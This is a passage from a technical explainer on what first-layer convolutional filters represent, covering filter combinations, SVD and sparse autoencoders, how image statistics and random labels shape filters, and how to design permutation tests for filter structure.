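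With a ReLU, the choice of filters matters. On a patch that is black except for a white left column and a white bottom row, V gives −2 and H gives 2, so the first network passes on 0 and 2 after the ReLU. The diagonal filters give 0 and −4, so the second network passes on only zeros. Training can therefore favor some sets of filters over others, but each filter still doesn't have to represent one feature. The next layer can add the outputs of V and H and respond most strongly when both are high, so the network can detect a diagonal without a diagonal filter.

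Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, measured how often combinations of filters do better than single ones. They used AlexNet and over 60,000 images labelled with 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. On two tasks, they compared the best single filter for each concept with a weighted combination of all the filters in the layer. In one task, they marked the positions where a filter's output was in its top 0.5% and measured the overlap with the labelled region. In the other, they predicted whether the image contained the concept. The table gives the share of concepts for which the combination did at least as well on images held out from training.

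| AlexNet layer | Locating the concept | Recognising its presence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| 2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| 3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| 4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| 5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

A combination of filters can match the best single filter by giving all the others zero weight, so the size of the improvement is more informative than whether the combination did at least as well. The improvement reached a factor of four for some colours, which are among the simplest concepts. When the combination did worse, the usual cause was overfitting. In the fifth layer, 103 of the 133 concepts that failed the recognition task had at most 20 positive training examples.

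The number of filters needed varied with the task. Performance at locating concepts with fifth-layer filters peaked at about 8 filters for materials and object parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Performance at recognising whether a concept was present levelled off by 50 filters for most kinds of concept, and was close to its best with about 15 for scenes.

Fong and Vedaldi also found that about 15% of first-layer filters were each the best single filter for locating at least 20 concepts. Some filters had to be shared, because the task had 682 concepts and the layer had only 64 filters. The concepts that share a filter may also be related. For example, one fifth-layer filter responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, which are easy to describe as a single feature.

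These results refute the idea that each labelled concept has its own filter. They are weaker evidence about how the network computes, because the combinations show what someone could extract from a layer, and the network's later layers may extract something else. Single filters are still relevant to the combinations. For 82% of concepts in the fifth layer, but only 47% in the first, filters that did well alone also tended to get more positive weight in the combination.

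One way to study a layer's filters together is to take the singular value decomposition of the layer's weights. In *The SVD of Convolutional Weights*, Praggastis, Brown and colleagues (2022) flatten each filter into a row, stack the rows into a matrix M, and factorise it as M = USVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular directions in the space of patches, so in the first layer they can be drawn as small images. The singular values in S measure how strongly the layer as a whole amplifies each direction, and U shows how much of each direction goes into each filter's output.

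For a layer with the vertical filter, the horizontal filter and their sum, the singular values are about 4.24, 2.45 and 0. The zero means that only two of the three filters are independent. The largest value corresponds to the diagonal of the sum filter and the next to the other diagonal, although two of the three filters are vertical or horizontal. If we remove the sum filter, both remaining singular values are 2.45, and any two directions at right angles in the same plane are equally valid. The decomposition finds the plane but can't identify the true detectors within it.

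Praggastis and colleagues argue that the directions with the largest singular values point to the features most important to the network. That is doubtful for a first layer, because the singular values don't reflect how much the patches vary in each direction. Whitening the two correlated pixels from earlier amplifies their difference more than four times as much as their sum, so the difference has a much larger singular value. But the difference varies so little in the images that both directions contribute equally to the variance of the outputs. The decomposition also leaves out the ReLU. Praggastis and colleagues cite evidence from Bau and colleagues that individual channels are more meaningful than random mixtures of them, which they attribute partly to non-linear functions acting on each channel separately.

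Sparse autoencoders look for directions in the outputs instead of the weights. Gorton, whose sparse autoencoders found the missing curve detectors in InceptionV1, approximates a layer's outputs x at one position as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x)dᵢ,

where b is a constant, each dᵢ is a direction across the channels, and fᵢ(x) is its strength at that position. Training penalises the strengths so that only a few are active at once. Unlike singular vectors, the directions don't have to be at right angles, and there can be more of them than channels. Gorton used twice as many in the first layer and eight times as many in the deepest two of the five layers she studied.

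The results help with filters that are hard to describe simply. One second-layer unit that Olah and colleagues had been unable to categorise splits into features for brightness gradients at various orientations, colour contrast and more complex striped textures. In a later layer, a unit that responds to boundaries with fur on one side splits into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur.

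A feature can also span several branches of a layer. Most InceptionV1 layers consist of parallel branches with filters of different sizes, and Gorton at first trained on single branches, expecting each feature to stay within one. When she trained on all the branches of a layer together, even the feature most concentrated in the 5×5 branch had only about 80% of its positive weight there. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) extends the method to later layers and reports specialised features in every 5×5 branch from mixed4a to mixed4e, so a branch can specialise even though many features involve several branches.

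A sparse autoencoder is trained to explain its input with few active features, and different sparsity penalties produce different features, as Gorton saw with the double-curve unit. These features are therefore candidates that need the same checks as single filters.

### Weights in later layers

Beyond the first layer, the same grid of weights can detect different things depending on its input channel. Suppose the top row of a 3×3 grid is positive and the bottom row negative. If the input channel responds to vertical edges, this grid favours vertical edges near the top of the patch over ones near the bottom. If the channel responds to green, the same grid favours green at the top.

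The labelled diagrams in *Visualizing Weights* supply this context, usually only for the input channels with the largest weights. Another method is to treat the weights of all the channels at each position in the filter as a single direction, and synthesise an image for that direction. For a unit that detects cars, the images for the upper positions show windows and those for the lower positions show wheels. This works badly if one position responds to several different things, because a single image can't show them all.

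Grouping input channels with similar roles also helps when there are hundreds of them. The researchers used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates the weights as sums of a few non-negative components. They applied it to six units that respond where fine texture meets a smoother area. Two groups of inputs, one for fine texture and one for coarse, accounted for much of the weights of all six units.

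Sometimes the structure is clearer across two layers than in one. Multiplying the weights of adjacent layers, while ignoring the non-linear functions between them, gives what the researchers call expanded weights. One unit in InceptionV1 gets its strongest inputs from units that distinguish black-and-white areas from coloured ones. Its expanded weights show that these inputs together detect an absence of colour in the centre.

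Ignoring the ReLU can also hide a connection. Let L and R be the amounts of fine texture on the left and right of a patch. Suppose one unit computes L − R, another computes R − L, and a boundary detector adds the two after their ReLUs. If L is 3 and R is 1, the two units pass on 2 and 0, so the detector gives 2. It also gives 2 when the values are swapped, and 0 when they are equal. But in the expanded weights, L − R and R − L cancel, as if fine texture had no effect. *Visualizing Weights* describes this kind of cancellation in InceptionV1's boundary detectors. To find such connections, it suggests calculating how strongly one unit can influence another in the most favourable case, or measuring the influence on particular images.

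A labelled diagram of weights is only as accurate as its labels. If an input channel responds to both curves and fur but its feature visualisation shows only a curve, anyone who relies on that visualisation to read the next layer's weights will overlook the fur. People also rarely inspect the long tail of small weights, and the researchers don't know how much of the computation it contains. For the curve detectors, drawn stimuli and a hand-built copy provided evidence that didn't rely on labels alone.

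A strong weight can be misleading even when the input channel is labeled correctly. A later-layer unit may have a strong weight from a "window" channel because windows are part of what it detects, or because that channel cancels something in another one. The second explanation is a serious possibility, given how poorly the weights did in the higher layers of VGG-16. Haufe and colleagues' formula can help here too, with the values of the input channels in place of pixels. For a 3×3 filter with 64 input channels, the formula needs a 576×576 covariance matrix, which a laptop can compute from a sample of patches.

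## How image statistics shape first-layer filters

The patch covariance relates a filter's weights to the pattern it picks up, and it also influences how training forms the filter. Under simplifying assumptions, we can use the covariance to predict how strongly a trained first layer will weight each kind of variation in a patch, without knowing which classes the network learned. This prediction is about the whole layer, so we first need a way to describe one.

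### The energy profile

Comparing two networks filter by filter is awkward, because they may learn the same filters in a different order or divide the same information among their filters differently. Chowers and Weiss avoid this by measuring how much weight all K filters together place on each principal component of the training patches:

e_i² = (1/K) Σ_k (w_kᵀu_i)².

Here w_k is the k-th filter and u_i is the i-th component, scaled to length 1. The energy profile is the list e₁, e₂, …, which has 27 entries for 3×3 colour filters.

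In a two-pixel example, the patch components are the sum direction (1, 1)/√2 and the difference direction (1, −1)/√2, and the layer has the filters (1, −1) and (1, 0). The first filter has a squared projection of 0 on the sum and 2 on the difference. The second has ½ on each. Averaging over the two filters gives ¼ and 1¼, and taking square roots gives the energy profile (0.50, 1.12). The layer is more than twice as sensitive to the difference as to the sum.

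In photographs, the components with the most variance are mostly smooth, and those with the least alternate from pixel to pixel. The profile therefore shows roughly how sensitive the layer is to coarse and fine patterns. It peaks in the middle because trained filters respond most strongly to patterns of intermediate fineness.

Chowers and Weiss compared networks by the correlation between their profiles. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes), and CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. The network was VGG11, an 11-layer VGG, except where the table lists another.

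| Comparison | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different random starts | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Different numbers of first-layer filters | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| True labels and random labels | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| VGG11 and ResNet18 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Trained filters and their random start | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.18 |

Replacing the true labels with random ones changed the profile less than switching architectures did, but more than a new random start did. The labels may therefore have some effect, though part of the difference from a new random start could come from longer training. Networks tend to need longer to fit random labels, and the theory below predicts that the profile shifts as training continues.

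### Deriving the profile from the patch covariance

To explain the consistency, Chowers and Weiss analyse a much simpler network. It has one convolutional layer and no ReLU, and its output is the sum of the filters' outputs, averaged over all positions in the image. Training minimises the squared difference between this output and the label.

The output of such a network depends only on the average filter w̄ and the average patch in the image. Each training step therefore changes every filter by the same amount. Let a_i be the weight that w̄ places on component i, λ_i² the variance of that component across patches, and b_i its covariance with the labels. Leaving out constant factors, one step of gradient descent with step size η is

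a_i ← a_i − η(λ_i² a_i − b_i).

Starting from zero, the repeated steps add up to a geometric series. After t steps,

a_i = b_i · (1 − (1 − ηλ_i²)^t) / λ_i².

The labels enter only through b_i. If they have no real relationship with the component, b_i would be zero with unlimited data, but any finite training set contains some correlation by chance. The typical size of this chance covariance is proportional to λ_i, because a component that varies more produces larger accidental sums. Substituting λ_i for b_i gives the formula for the energy profile:

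e_i ∝ |1 − (1 − ηλ_i²)^t| / λ_i.

The labels drop out of the formula, so it predicts the same profile for true and random labels. This requires small starting weights, labels that are uncorrelated with each component, and patches within an image that are uncorrelated with one another.

The table works the formula out for three components with η = 0.05.

| Variance λ² | 1 step | 20 steps | 200 steps | Unlimited steps |
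|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 2.00 | 3.16 |

The network learns high-variance components fastest, but their weights soon reach a limit of 1/λ, where λ is the component's variance. Low-variance components have higher limits and approach them slowly. After 20 steps the middle component has the largest weight, because the highest-variance component has already reached its low limit and the lowest-variance component has hardly started to grow. With unlimited steps every weight reaches 1/λ, which is whitening. If training stops earlier, the network has whitened only its high-variance components.

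The assumption about labels seems reasonable for ordinary classification. Chowers and Weiss measured the correlation between labels and components on CIFAR-10 and on ten ImageNet classes, and it was close to zero throughout. A few neighbouring pixels contain very little information about whether a photograph shows a dog or a truck.

The assumption about patches is much harder to defend, because neighbouring patches overlap and even distant parts of a photograph are correlated. Each position in the filter passes over nearly the same pixels as the image is scanned, so the average patch of a photograph is almost uniform within each colour and would give this model almost no information about edges. The proof therefore can't directly explain how a network learns edge filters from photographs, and the case for the formula rests on how well it describes real networks.

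### How well the formula fits real networks

For each real network, Chowers and Weiss kept the step size constant and chose the number of steps t that best matched the formula to the measured profile. The correlation between the two averaged 0.90 for five ImageNet models, 0.94 for VGG11 on CIFAR-10 and 0.96 on CelebA. For five two-class subsets of CIFAR-10, such as dogs against cats, it ranged from 0.91 to 0.96. For random starting filters, it was about 0.1.

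That is a good result for a formula with one adjustable number. However, both curves are fairly smooth with a single peak, and such curves correlate highly whenever their peaks roughly coincide, so a different theory that also predicted a peak in the middle might do nearly as well.

The theory also predicts that trained filters partly remove the correlation between distant positions. Positions ten pixels apart had a correlation of over 0.5, which random filters barely changed. Trained filters reduced it to around 0.2, while perfect whitening would have reduced it to zero.

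Changing the data provides more convincing evidence. In one experiment, Chowers and Weiss multiplied a single component by a constant in every patch and set up the first layer so that its patches did not overlap. When they adjusted that component's variance in the formula to match, the formula still described the profiles of VGG networks trained with true labels.

In the other experiment, they sorted the CIFAR-10 images by how much energy their patches had in one component and divided them into ten equal classes, so an image's class depended on how much of one small pattern it contained. They did this for each of the 27 components. With labels based on the 15th, the correlation between the true-label and random-label profiles fell to around 0. The effect was larger for components that the network gave little weight under random labels.

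First-layer filters can therefore depend on the task if the task depends on patch-sized patterns. This experiment also goes somewhat beyond the linear theory, because a network with ReLUs can use the energy of a component (its squared strength) even when the component's positive and negative values cancel on average, which the linear model can't do.

### What random labels teach a network

Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, had already proved a related result that doesn't require a linear network. If the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, the starting filters favour no direction, and the labels are random, then the covariance of the trained first-layer filters is aligned with the covariance of the inputs. The two matrices have the same eigenvectors when the principal components of the inputs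 all have different variances.

The proof uses symmetry. Reversing the sign of one component in every input leaves a Gaussian distribution with mean zero unchanged. It also leaves the distribution of starting filters unchanged, and random labels don't depend on the inputs. The distribution of trained filters must therefore have the same symmetry. Reversing one component changes the sign of the average product of a filter's weights on that component and any other, but symmetry requires this average to stay the same, so it must be zero. Weights on different components are therefore uncorrelated, and the components are the eigenvectors of the filter covariance.

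This argument works for any number of classes, any learning rate and a wide range of architectures. It applies to the average over many training runs, or to an infinitely wide layer, and it fails if the labels depend on the inputs or the inputs aren't Gaussian. Maennel and colleagues nevertheless found close alignment throughout training on CIFAR-10, with both random and true labels. They attribute the alignment with true labels to small patches being nearly independent of the label, much as Chowers and Weiss later measured.

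Symmetry determines the eigenvectors of the filter covariance but not how much weight each one gets. Maennel and colleagues measured these weights and found that they first rise and then fall as the variance of the data along the eigenvector increases, though either the rise or the fall can be missing. They suggested, without a formal argument, that the weights rise because high variance speeds up learning, and fall because the network compensates for eigenvectors that would otherwise dominate the output. The formula from the linear network gives the same pattern.

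They also trained 70 networks on CIFAR-10 with random labels, each with 64 first-layer filters of 5×5 pixels. The leading eigenvectors of the pooled filter covariance clearly resembled components of the image patches, but the alignment was not obvious by eye in the individual filters. Someone looking at only a few of these filters could easily conclude that the network had learned nothing about the images from training on random labels.

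What a network learns about the images can speed up later training. Maennel and colleagues trained VGG16 on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels, then on 25,000 different images. Before the second round, they scaled the weights back to their original size, because training tends to enlarge weights, which alone can change the speed of later learning. In one setting, the network learned the second set faster than one trained from scratch, whether the new labels were true or random.

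With a different starting scale and number of random classes, the same procedure slowed later learning. Many units in the later layers stopped responding to most images once the task changed, which left the network with less usable capacity. Wider layers reduced the problem. In both settings, networks pretrained on random labels reached lower final test accuracy on the true labels than networks trained from scratch, so the random labels at best made training faster.

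To find out what the first layer contributed to the faster learning, the team used a small network with one convolutional layer. They replaced the filters learned from random labels with new ones drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance. The new filters reproduced almost all of the speed-up, so the benefit came from how the layer as a whole distributed its weight over the components rather than from the particular filters.

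The team also constructed starting filters without training on random labels. They took the components from the images, assumed a reasonable set of weights for them, and repeated the procedure for later layers using the outputs of earlier ones. In a network with three convolutional layers, these filters raised test accuracy after 100 training steps from 31% to 40%. After 1,000 steps the gain was smaller, from 53% to 56%.

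### What the profile leaves open

The energy profile does not determine the shape of any filter, because it stays the same if we mix the filters by an orthogonal transformation, such as a rotation. For example, the two-pixel patches with variance 1 and covariance 0.9 have components with variances of 1.9 and 0.1. Dividing each component by its standard deviation gives the whitening filters (0.51, 0.51) and (2.24, −2.24), but the filters (1.94, −1.22) and (−1.22, 1.94) also whiten the patches.

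The first pair is a brightness filter and an edge filter. The second pair is two copies of a small centre-surround filter, one for each pixel. Both pairs, and every rotation between them, have exactly the same energy profile. A theory can therefore predict this profile perfectly without determining whether the layer contains edge filters, centre-surround filters or mixtures that look like neither.

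The linear model also cannot explain why real first layers contain filters with many orientations and colours. It changes every filter by the same amount, so if the starting weights are small, all the filters end up nearly identical.

### Statistics beyond the covariance

One candidate is the structure in images that the covariance doesn't capture. Two collections of two-pixel patches can differ in this structure but have the same covariance. In collection A, one pixel is 0 and the other is √2 or −√2. In collection B, each pixel is independently 1 or −1. In both, every pixel has variance 1 and the covariance between pixels is 0, so the patches have no preferred principal components and whitening leaves them unchanged.

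The collections still differ. The table shows the average fourth power of a filter's output, which is larger when strong outputs are rare but extreme.

| Filter | Collection A | Collection B | Gaussian patches with the same covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| (1, 1)/√2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

For Gaussian patches, the output of every filter of length 1 has a fourth moment of 3, so no filter stands out. In A the single-pixel filter stands out, and in B the filter that sums the pixels does. Fourth-order statistics can therefore single out one filter where the covariance can't distinguish between rotations. Photographs have this kind of fourth-order structure because edges make the values of many pixels change together and abruptly.

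Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, tested whether sharp edges in images affect what a network learns. They generated 28×28 images by drawing smooth random fields and applying to each pixel a function that flattens out at high and low values. A high gain makes this function steeper, which turns gradual transitions into sharp edges. A network with 100 hidden units learned to distinguish two classes of these images, which differed in the distance over which their pixels were correlated.

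The researchers then trained the same network on Gaussian images that had, for each class, the same covariance as the sharpened images. These controls look blurred because they keep the correlations between pairs of pixels but lose the edges.

On the images with edges, about half the hidden units developed strong weights in one small region and weights near zero elsewhere. The rest developed patterns that oscillate across the whole image. On the Gaussian images, all the units developed extended wave-like patterns. Ingrosso and Goldt measured the difference with

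IPR(w) = Σ_i w_i⁴ / (Σ_i w_i²)²,

which is 1 if all the weight is on one pixel and 1/784 if it is spread evenly over a 28×28 image. It rose during training for the localised units and stayed near zero throughout on the Gaussian images. Since the two kinds of image had the same covariance, the localised weights must have come from higher-order structure.

At the start of training, the network's test error was the same for both kinds of image. The errors diverged only when the weights began to localise. At least in this setting, the network learned first from the covariance and later from the finer structure. This may help explain why a theory based on covariance alone describes so much of a real first layer.

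Ingrosso and Goldt also studied a single unit whose training equation has one part that depends on the covariance and another that depends on a fourth-order statistic, which is zero for Gaussian inputs. When they removed the fourth-order part, the weights no longer localised, however sharp the images were. *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* (2025) derives the learning process for a single non-linear neuron in more detail and reports that its predictions extend to networks with many neurons. Linear networks can't show this localisation because their learning depends only on the covariance of the inputs and the covariance between inputs and labels.

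These experiments used synthetic images, and the Gaussian comparison involved units connected to every pixel. The result doesn't explain why the weights of a 3×3 filter are local, because the architecture already confines them to a small region. Ingrosso and Goldt also trained a convolutional network on a one-dimensional version of the task, with filters between 9 and 59 pixels wide. Its filters strongly resembled the localised weights of the fully connected network. Higher-order structure therefore plausibly influences the shape of convolutional filters too, but this experiment doesn't show how much it influences edge filters learned from photographs.

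### Accounts based on gradients

Another line of work starts from the trained network's output and asks which changes to a patch would affect it most. If we stack the filters as the rows of a matrix W, then WᵀW is, up to a constant, their covariance around zero. The energy profile comes from this matrix too, since e_i² = u_iᵀWᵀWu_i / K. Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks*, propose that after training

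WᵀW ∝ average of g gᵀ,

where g is the gradient of the network's output with respect to the pixels of one patch, and the average covers all patches. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) had proposed a similar relationship for fully connected networks.

In pre-trained AlexNet, VGG and ResNet models, the correlation between the two sides was above 0.9 for most layers, and it was lower before training. Beaglehole and colleagues also proved that the relationship holds after one step of gradient descent from zero weights, under certain conditions on the rest of the network.

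Some of this agreement follows from the chain rule. A first-layer filter affects the output only through its own response, so g = Wᵀd, where d is the gradient with respect to the filters' responses. The average of g gᵀ is then WᵀDW, where D is the average of d dᵀ. If the later layers were equally sensitive to every response and the entries of d were uncorrelated, D would be a multiple of the identity matrix, and the average of g gᵀ would be proportional to WᵀW for any filters. The correlation rises during training, so the chain rule doesn't explain all of the agreement, but a high correlation alone is little evidence about why W has its particular form.

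Beaglehole and colleagues' experiment with kernel machines is a better test of the filters' origin. Kernel machines predict from the similarity between images and have no filters to train. The researchers fitted one to SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and computed the average of g gᵀ. They used this average to reweight the pixels in each patch, fitted the machine again, and repeated these steps. The leading eigenvectors of the average resembled edge detectors, and the same reweighting picked out edges in ImageNet photographs.

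This is good evidence that edge detectors don't require a neural network trained in the usual way. The team concludes that they arise from the nature of the task, which here includes images and labels. The main experiments don't include random labels, which could separate their effects. Given the random-label results for ordinary networks, the images are the more likely source.

Two replies show that the proposed relationship isn't a general law. In *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025) prove that the right exponent depends on depth. In a linear network with L layers, WᵀW equals the average of g gᵀ, raised to the power 1/L, if training is continuous and the layers start balanced. With weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights, the network approaches this relationship even from an unbalanced start.

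They also give a simple non-linear counterexample. Suppose the target is ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), and the inputs are equally likely to have any combination of signs. A two-layer network with the filters (1, 0) and (0, 1) computes this exactly, so WᵀW is the identity matrix. But the average of g gᵀ has ½ on the diagonal and ¼ elsewhere, because both inputs are positive a quarter of the time. No power of that matrix is proportional to the identity.

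In *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025) construct a more extreme case in which almost every training example is the same. The gradient average reflects that common example, while most of the weight is used to compute the answer for rare ones. The cosine similarity between the gradient average and WᵀW was below 0.068. Their alternative formula, derived from the conditions at the end of training, had a cosine similarity of 0.994 with WᵀW.

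Their starting point is useful for interpreting filters. When training with weight decay has converged, the pull of the training data on each weight exactly balances the shrinkage. Applied to a convolutional layer, where the same filter acts on every patch, this gives

w_k = −(1/(ρn)) Σ δ_k(p) p.

The sum runs over all patches p in the n training images, ρ is the strength of the weight decay, and δ_k(p) is the derivative of the loss for the image containing p with respect to the filter's pre-ReLU output on p. Every filter is therefore a weighted sum of training patches. The formula applies only at convergence, and Boix-Adsera and colleagues found that their related formula matched the weights poorly for most of training.

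The patches in this sum come from the images, and the labels affect only the coefficients. If every training patch were uniform, every filter would be uniform too, whatever the labels. With ordinary photographs, random labels change the coefficients but the patches stay the same, which makes it less surprising that the resulting layers are so similar.

An image-like first layer is therefore good evidence that neighbouring pixels in the training images were correlated, and perhaps that the images contained edges. It is weak evidence about which photographs were used, since the profiles are similar across collections, and about what the network learned to do with them. To conclude anything about the task from first-layer filters, we would need to find that they differ from the filters of the same network trained on the same images with random labels.

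## How to build a permutation test for filter structure

Training on random labels separates the influence of the task from that of the images. To test whether the arrangement of the pixels matters, we can keep the labels and scramble every image with the same pixel permutation, as Ivan (2019) did in *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data*. Training the same network on several such permutations shows how much structure its filters acquire without the natural arrangement.

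### The procedure

The null hypothesis is that the natural arrangement of pixels yields filters no more structured than a random arrangement does. The test has five steps.

1. Choose a statistic T, a single number that measures the structure of a whole first layer. Fix the network, the training schedule and the number of permutations m as well.
2. Train the network on the natural images from a random start and compute T.
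3. Draw m random permutations. For each one, rearrange all the images, train the same network from scratch with a new random seed and compute T again.
4. Count the permuted runs whose T is at least as large as the natural run's, and call this number b.
5. Compute p = (b + 1)/(m + 1).

With 19 permutations, the smallest possible p is 1/20, or 0.05, and the natural network reaches it only by scoring higher than every permuted one. If one permuted network ties or beats it, p is 0.10. With 39 permutations, p is still 0.05 when one permuted network does so. The number of permutations, m, should be fixed in advance, because adding runs until p falls below 0.05 produces too many false positives.

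Step 2 should use a new network. People usually think of testing filters after seeing some that look striking. If they use that same network in the test, they are comparing a natural run picked for its high score with permuted runs that were not picked that way.

Many training programs shift or flip images at random to add variety, which can spoil the comparison if it happens after the permutation. A shift of one pixel then moves every value away from the position the permutation gave it, so the permutation is no longer fixed. Making these changes before permuting avoids the problem. Ivan avoided it by leaving them out. He also used the same permutation for the red, green and blue values, so each pixel keeps its colour. A filter trained on these images can still have structure across its colour channels, so a measure of spatial structure should work within each channel.

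The energy profile shifts as training continues, and a network may learn more slowly from scrambled images, so after the same number of steps its filters might be at an earlier stage. Saving the weights at intervals allows comparison both after equal numbers of steps and at equal training loss. One of these should be chosen in advance as the main comparison. Computing T for the untrained networks also helps, because permuted runs that score the same as their random starts may have learned very little in the first layer.

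### Where the p-value comes from

If the null hypothesis is true, the natural arrangement is like one more random draw, so the natural network is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all m + 1 networks. The probability that at most b of the others score as high is then (b + 1)/(m + 1), assuming no ties. Ties count towards b, which makes the test more conservative. This holds for any statistic and doesn't require a bell-shaped distribution.

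A common mistake is to use b/m, the plain share of permuted runs that did as well. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that this gives too many false positives. If we reject the null hypothesis whenever b/m is at most α, the actual false positive rate is

(⌊mα⌋ + 1)/(m + 1),

where ⌊mα⌋ is mα rounded down. With 20 permutations and α = 0.05, we would reject when b is 0 or 1, which happens in 2 of 21 equally likely cases. The false positive rate is 9.5%, almost twice what we intended.

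The plain share can also be zero. This is impossible if we try every permutation, because the original arrangement is one of them and does as well as itself. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves Phipson and Smyth's formulas and describes an equivalent procedure, which adds the original arrangement to the list of random ones, counts how many on this longer list do at least as well as the original, and divides by the list's length.

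The formula (b + 1)/(m + 1) is exact when the permutations are all different and none reproduces the original. When permutations can repeat, Phipson and Smyth show that it gives a slightly larger p than the exact calculation. This makes no practical difference for whole images, because the number of ways to arrange 784 pixels has more than 1,900 digits.

A p of 0.05 from 19 permutations does not measure the size of the difference. Suppose the permuted networks all score between −0.15 and −0.10. A natural network would get the same p whether it scored −0.09 or 0.40. The second result is much stronger evidence of structure, so a report of the test should include the individual scores.

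### Networks, not filters, are the sample

The filters in one network are not independent, because they share their training images, the order of those images and all the later layers. They also affect each other during training, since the errors used to update one filter's weights depend on what the other filters already supply. Training only two networks, one on natural and one on scrambled images, would take less compute. A standard test comparing their filters would probably give a tiny p-value, but it would wrongly treat the 64 filters in each network as independent observations.

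Even weak dependence between filters makes their average much less precise. If the scores of any two filters in a network have a correlation of ρ, the average of 64 filters is only as precise as the average of 64/(1 + 63ρ) independent ones. For ρ = 0.1, an invented but modest value, that is about nine. With one network of each kind, we also can't measure how much networks differ from one another, which is the variation that matters for a claim about the images. The unit of replication is therefore the trained network, and its filters contribute to a single value of T.

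Training several networks on each arrangement can make the scores less noisy. Each arrangement's average score then replaces T, but m still counts arrangements, so with five networks on each of three permutations, the smallest possible p is 1/4, not 1/16.

A paired design is often more efficient. For each pair, we train one network on natural images and one on scrambled images, with the same starting weights and the same order of examples, and subtract the second score from the first. If the arrangement of pixels has no effect, each difference is as likely to be negative as positive. Five pairs have 2⁵ = 32 equally likely combinations of signs, so if the network trained on natural images scores higher in all five, the one-sided p is 1/32, or about 0.03. With four pairs, the smallest possible p is 1/16, which is above 0.05. A two-sided test, which also counts results in the opposite direction,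 needs six pairs to get below 0.05.

Suppose the differences are 0.31, 0.28, 0.35, −0.02 and 0.30, which add up to 1.22. Of the 32 possible combinations of signs, only one other gives a sum at least that large, the one where every difference is positive. So p is 2/32, or about 0.06. With five pairs, a single tiny reversal is enough to raise p above the usual 0.05 threshold, so planning for seven or eight pairs is safer.

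Each pair should have a new permutation, because if all five shared one, the result could be due to a peculiarity of that permutation. The natural networks still share a single arrangement, so the paired test measures something slightly different from the ranking test. With enough pairs, it would detect that the natural arrangement scores slightly above the average of random ones, even if many random arrangements score higher.

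Matched starting weights help more when the trained filters still strongly reflect them. They may help little for the energy profile, since trained profiles in Chowers and Weiss's networks barely resembled the random ones they started from. Ten networks trained without pairing would allow 252 ways to choose which five are the natural ones, so the smallest possible p would be 1/252. Pairing has the advantage of removing any variation the two networks in a pair share.

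### A fully connected network as a control

In a fully connected layer, every unit has its own weight for every pixel, and nothing in the design specifies which pixels are neighbours. Scrambling the images should therefore change the results of a network of such layers only by chance. If the change is larger than that, something is wrong with the experiment.

*Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) proves that a fully-connected network learns the same way when its pixels and first-layer weights are rearranged to match. Let P be the matrix that rearranges the pixels, so that a scrambled image is Px, and let W be the first-layer weights. The layer's weighted sums for a natural image are Wx. An otherwise identical network with the rearranged weights WPᵀ computes WPᵀPx = Wx for the scrambled image, because Pᵀ undoes the rearrangement.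 Both networks therefore make the same prediction and the same error. Each weight's gradient depends on that error and on the pixel the weight multiplies, so the updates are also the same, in rearranged order. The second network remains a rearranged copy of the first after any number of steps.

One training step on two pixels shows how this works. Let the weights be (1, 2), the pixels (3, 1), the target 4 and the step size 0.1. The output is 5, so the error is 1 and the step subtracts 0.1 times the pixels, which gives new weights of (0.7, 1.9). If we swap the order of the two weights and the order of the two pixels, the output is again 5 and the new weights are (1.9, 0.7).

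If the starting weights are independent draws from the same distribution, there is no need to rearrange them to match the images, because a rearranged set is just as likely as the original. Training on scrambled images therefore gives the same distribution of outcomes as training on natural ones, except that the first-layer weights are in a different order. Li and colleagues list the algorithms for which this is true, including Adam and AdaGrad, which adjust the step size for each weight separately. With ordinary gradient descent from Gaussian starting weights, even rotating the data, which mixes pixel values together, makes no difference. This isn't true of Adam, because its step sizes belong to individual weights.

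The fully connected control is most useful for finding mistakes. If it does clearly worse on scrambled images, the program may have scrambled the test images differently from the training images, or shifted the images after permuting them. Ivan included a fully connected network for this reason, and its accuracy hardly changed. The network's weights look like noise when displayed in the scrambled order, even though it has learned just as much. If we move each weight back to its pixel's original position, any pattern should reappear.

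A convolutional layer doesn't meet the proof's conditions. We can write it as a fully connected layer in which most weights are fixed at zero and the others repeat the same few values at every position. Rearranging those weights to match the scrambled pixels would put non-zero weights where the convolutional layer requires zeros. So its filters are applied to whatever pixels the permutation has placed next to each other.

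Almost none of those pixels were neighbours before. A 28×28 image has 1,512 pairs of horizontal or vertical neighbours among 306,936 possible pairs of pixels. After a random permutation, each original pair has a probability of 1,512/306,936, or about 0.5%, of being neighbours again, so about 7 pairs remain neighbours on average. For an n×n image the expected number is 8(n − 1)/(n + 1), which is always below 8. Discarding permutations that don't look random enough is unnecessary and would undermine the ranking argument.

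### A cheaper test inside one filter

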